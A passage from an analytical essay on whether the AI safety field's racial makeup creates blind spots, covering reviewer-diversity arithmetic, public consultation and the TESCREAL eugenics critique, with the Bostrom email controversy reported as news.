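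| Reviewers | Chance that nobody notices a danger |
|---|---|
| Five with independent errors | 0.03% |
| Five with a shared blind spot | 10% |
| Four with the blind spot, and a newcomer who misses half of what falls into it | 5% |
| Four with the blind spot, and a newcomer whose errors are independent of theirs | 2% |

Replacing one reviewer cuts the failure rate by half or more, even though the newcomer is no better than the others. This is a good argument for hiring someone who makes different mistakes. It supports hiring people of a different race only to the extent that people of different races make different mistakes.

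Some evidence suggests that the field does overlook racial harms. Silva and Oduro cite studies which found that methods for making language models less offensive, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, can harm people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety methods, but researchers published the findings as work on ethics. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used safety terms to describe the racial harm.

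Their other result, that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race, is weaker evidence than it looks. The classification put papers about social bias in language models in the ethics category unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem of highly capable systems, so many papers about race could not have counted as safety papers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely partly on the vocabulary test, which does not depend on the category.

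Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) refer to harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. If safety papers discussed such harm as often as ethics papers do, and mentioned race in the same proportion of those discussions as they do now, about 55 would mention race instead of eight. The few mentions of race thus largely reflect a wider tendency to write about models rather than the people they affect. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive behaviour, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

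Critics of diversity hiring reply that race is an indirect way to find people who think differently, and that an organisation could look directly for the viewpoints it wants. They give conservatives as an example of a group that is missing despite its relevance to policy. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents were on the left or centre-left and fewer than 5% on the right or centre-right. Being white made little difference to which causes respondents favoured. People of colour who join effective altruism may have much the same priorities as its white members, perhaps because those priorities attracted them to it.

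Training could also make people think more alike. BASE's use of ARENA and other established courses should help its fellows get jobs in the field, but it may pass on the assumptions that BASE hopes they will challenge. BASE also plans to address the problem more directly by looking for failures of AI systems in data from underrepresented groups. Researchers of any race could do that work, though people who speak a dialect or have lived with a particular kind of discrimination may be quicker to notice what needs testing.

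Nationality may matter as much as race. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that Western discussions of fairness often centre on race and gender, and cites researchers who argue that the AI community is therefore likely to neglect problems in India and other non-Western countries. A racially mixed team of Americans could neglect the same problems. *Who is AGI for and who benefits from AGI?* gives a reason to act early. If highly capable systems take on the values and blind spots of the people who build them, later researchers may find it hard to make those systems accommodate very different outlooks.

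The blind-spot criticism depends on few people from a group working on the relevant teams, and on members of that group noticing things their colleagues miss. If 5.4% of safety researchers were Black, as among American software developers, about 57% of ten-person teams drawn at random would still have no Black member. At 12.7%, the Black share of all American workers, the figure would be 26%. Having outside reviewers from many backgrounds examine the field's work would therefore address blind spots better than relying on the composition of each team.

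### Deciding on everyone's behalf

Advanced AI will affect people who had no part in choosing how to make it safe. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarises one version of the criticism, that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them, while minority groups bear the harms from systems already in use.

Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, made the criticism more personal in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He said that if "brown people don't have a voice", nobody will produce a solution that benefits him, because they cannot know how he feels. The same article describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 as mostly male and "nearly all white". This is a reporter's impression of a few dozen to a couple of hundred activists, so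 it is weak evidence of who works in the field.

Company policies are firmer evidence about who makes decisions. Large AI developers publish frameworks that list which dangerous model abilities would require extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro object that companies write these internally, without public deliberation, and that most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not racial discrimination. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

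One reply is that some dangers threaten everyone and should come first. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that other issues won't matter if humanity is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called machines replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If they are right about the danger, reducing it helps people of every race. But it doesn't follow that a small group should choose the remedy, because a policy against a shared danger can burden some groups much more than others.

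In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, accuses people who care about diversity of deliberately confusing extinction risk with questions such as who appears in AI-generated pictures. He is right that these are different problems, but an organisation can define safety narrowly and still ask whether too few people have a say in its decisions, so his argument does not answer Singh's objection.

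The commentator Anton Leicht gives a more practical reply in Transformer. He thinks that the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a popular movement could damage both. A coalition that tried to address everyone's concerns might also drop extinction risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. He thinks the people AI affects most will fight hardest, so a movement that leaves them out weakens itself.

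In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. This supports Leicht's fear that a more representative movement would pay less attention to existential risk. It also means that race is not the main reason the field's priorities differ from the public's, because white people ranked existential risk last too. A field with the same racial make-up as the country could still consist entirely of people with unusual views about AI.

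BASE also argues that serious progress on a global pause or a safety treaty needs researchers from regions such as Africa and Latin America. Expertise in those regions would probably help their governments negotiate an agreement and trust it. But this argument supports including researchers who live in those countries or have close ties to them. Whatever its other merits, hiring more Black Americans or Black Britons would do much less for a treaty.

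This criticism compares the field with the public, so a match with computer science would weaken it less than the other criticisms that depend on who works in the field. Hispanic people are 20.0% of American workers and 6.1% of software developers, so a field that had the software industry's racial makeup would still be far from representative. Even a field with perfect racial representation would leave out most occupations, incomes and countries, and its researchers would still be unelected. Public consultation and democratic control of the important decisions would answer the criticism better than hiring could.

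### Descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most serious accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these concern technology that would greatly extend human abilities, create superhuman minds or spread intelligent life through space. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarises their 2024 paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above human level) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist and other discriminatory attitudes therefore remain widespread in the movement to build it, and that the language of "safety" helps the movement avoid accountability.

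Silva and Oduro develop this point using the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argues that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all humanity. They infer that AI safety defines a catastrophe as something that would affect that man. On their account, harm to Black people therefore does not count as a catastrophe, however severe it is.

In the most detailed reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both assume that AI will transform the future and that intelligent life should spread through space. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. But sharing assumptions does not make people followers of a single ideology, and many people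 worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human extinction within 30 years has reason to work on it for the sake of people already alive, whatever they think about distant generations or colonising space. This is a strong answer to the claim that AI safety depends on longtermism. It also fits the principle that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who first made it. For example, the origins of a researcher's philosophy don't invalidate a test showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

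Most of Brennan's essay, however, is about the charge that these ideas are dangerous, and less of it is about eugenics. The history could still matter if old assumptions affect present decisions, for instance if people in the field treat intelligence as a measure of human worth. Showing that would require evidence about what today's researchers believe or how they treat colleagues. Showing that their ideas descend from those of earlier thinkers is not enough, particularly when the ideas of people who oppose AI safety work descend equally from the same thinkers.

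The best-known evidence for the charge is an email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk of extinction from AI to a wide audience. According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he wrote to a mailing list for Extropians in 1996, as a student, that Black people were "more stupid than whites", said he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur. He released the email himself on 9 January 2023 because he feared someone else was about to. His *Apology for an Old Email* repudiated it and blamed unequal education, nutrition and healthcare for some disparities in cognitive capacity, but left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Oxford University, his employer, told the student newspaper Cherwell that it condemned the views he had expressed.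 The university's investigation concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023) condemned his words on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism and said that "all people count equally". Some members thought this unfair to Bostrom or too much like public relations, and the centre later apologised for posting a text drafted for journalists. Habiba Islam wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* that Bostrom had failed to take full responsibility, and that environmental differences explain gaps in attainment much better than genetic ones. Black members disagreed with one another. In *I support Bostrom*, a Nigerian in Britain who was training for AI safety work called the email distasteful but respected Bostrom for not professing views he did not hold. Another Black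 commenter replied that the belief itself was false and harmful, and that the apology had deeply hurt most of the Black people they had discussed it with.

One man's email cannot show what a field of more than a thousand people thinks, although his influence makes it more relevant than a stranger's would be. It could also have discouraged people from joining. The EA Survey shows no such general effect, since people who joined around 2024 were more racially diverse than those who joined around 2022. The number of Black people joining could easily have fallen even so.

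Gebru and Torres's eugenics criticism is about the field's ideas, so it could be true or false whatever the field's racial composition. Hiring more people of colour would neither confirm nor refute it, though it might change how often colleagues challenge those ideas.
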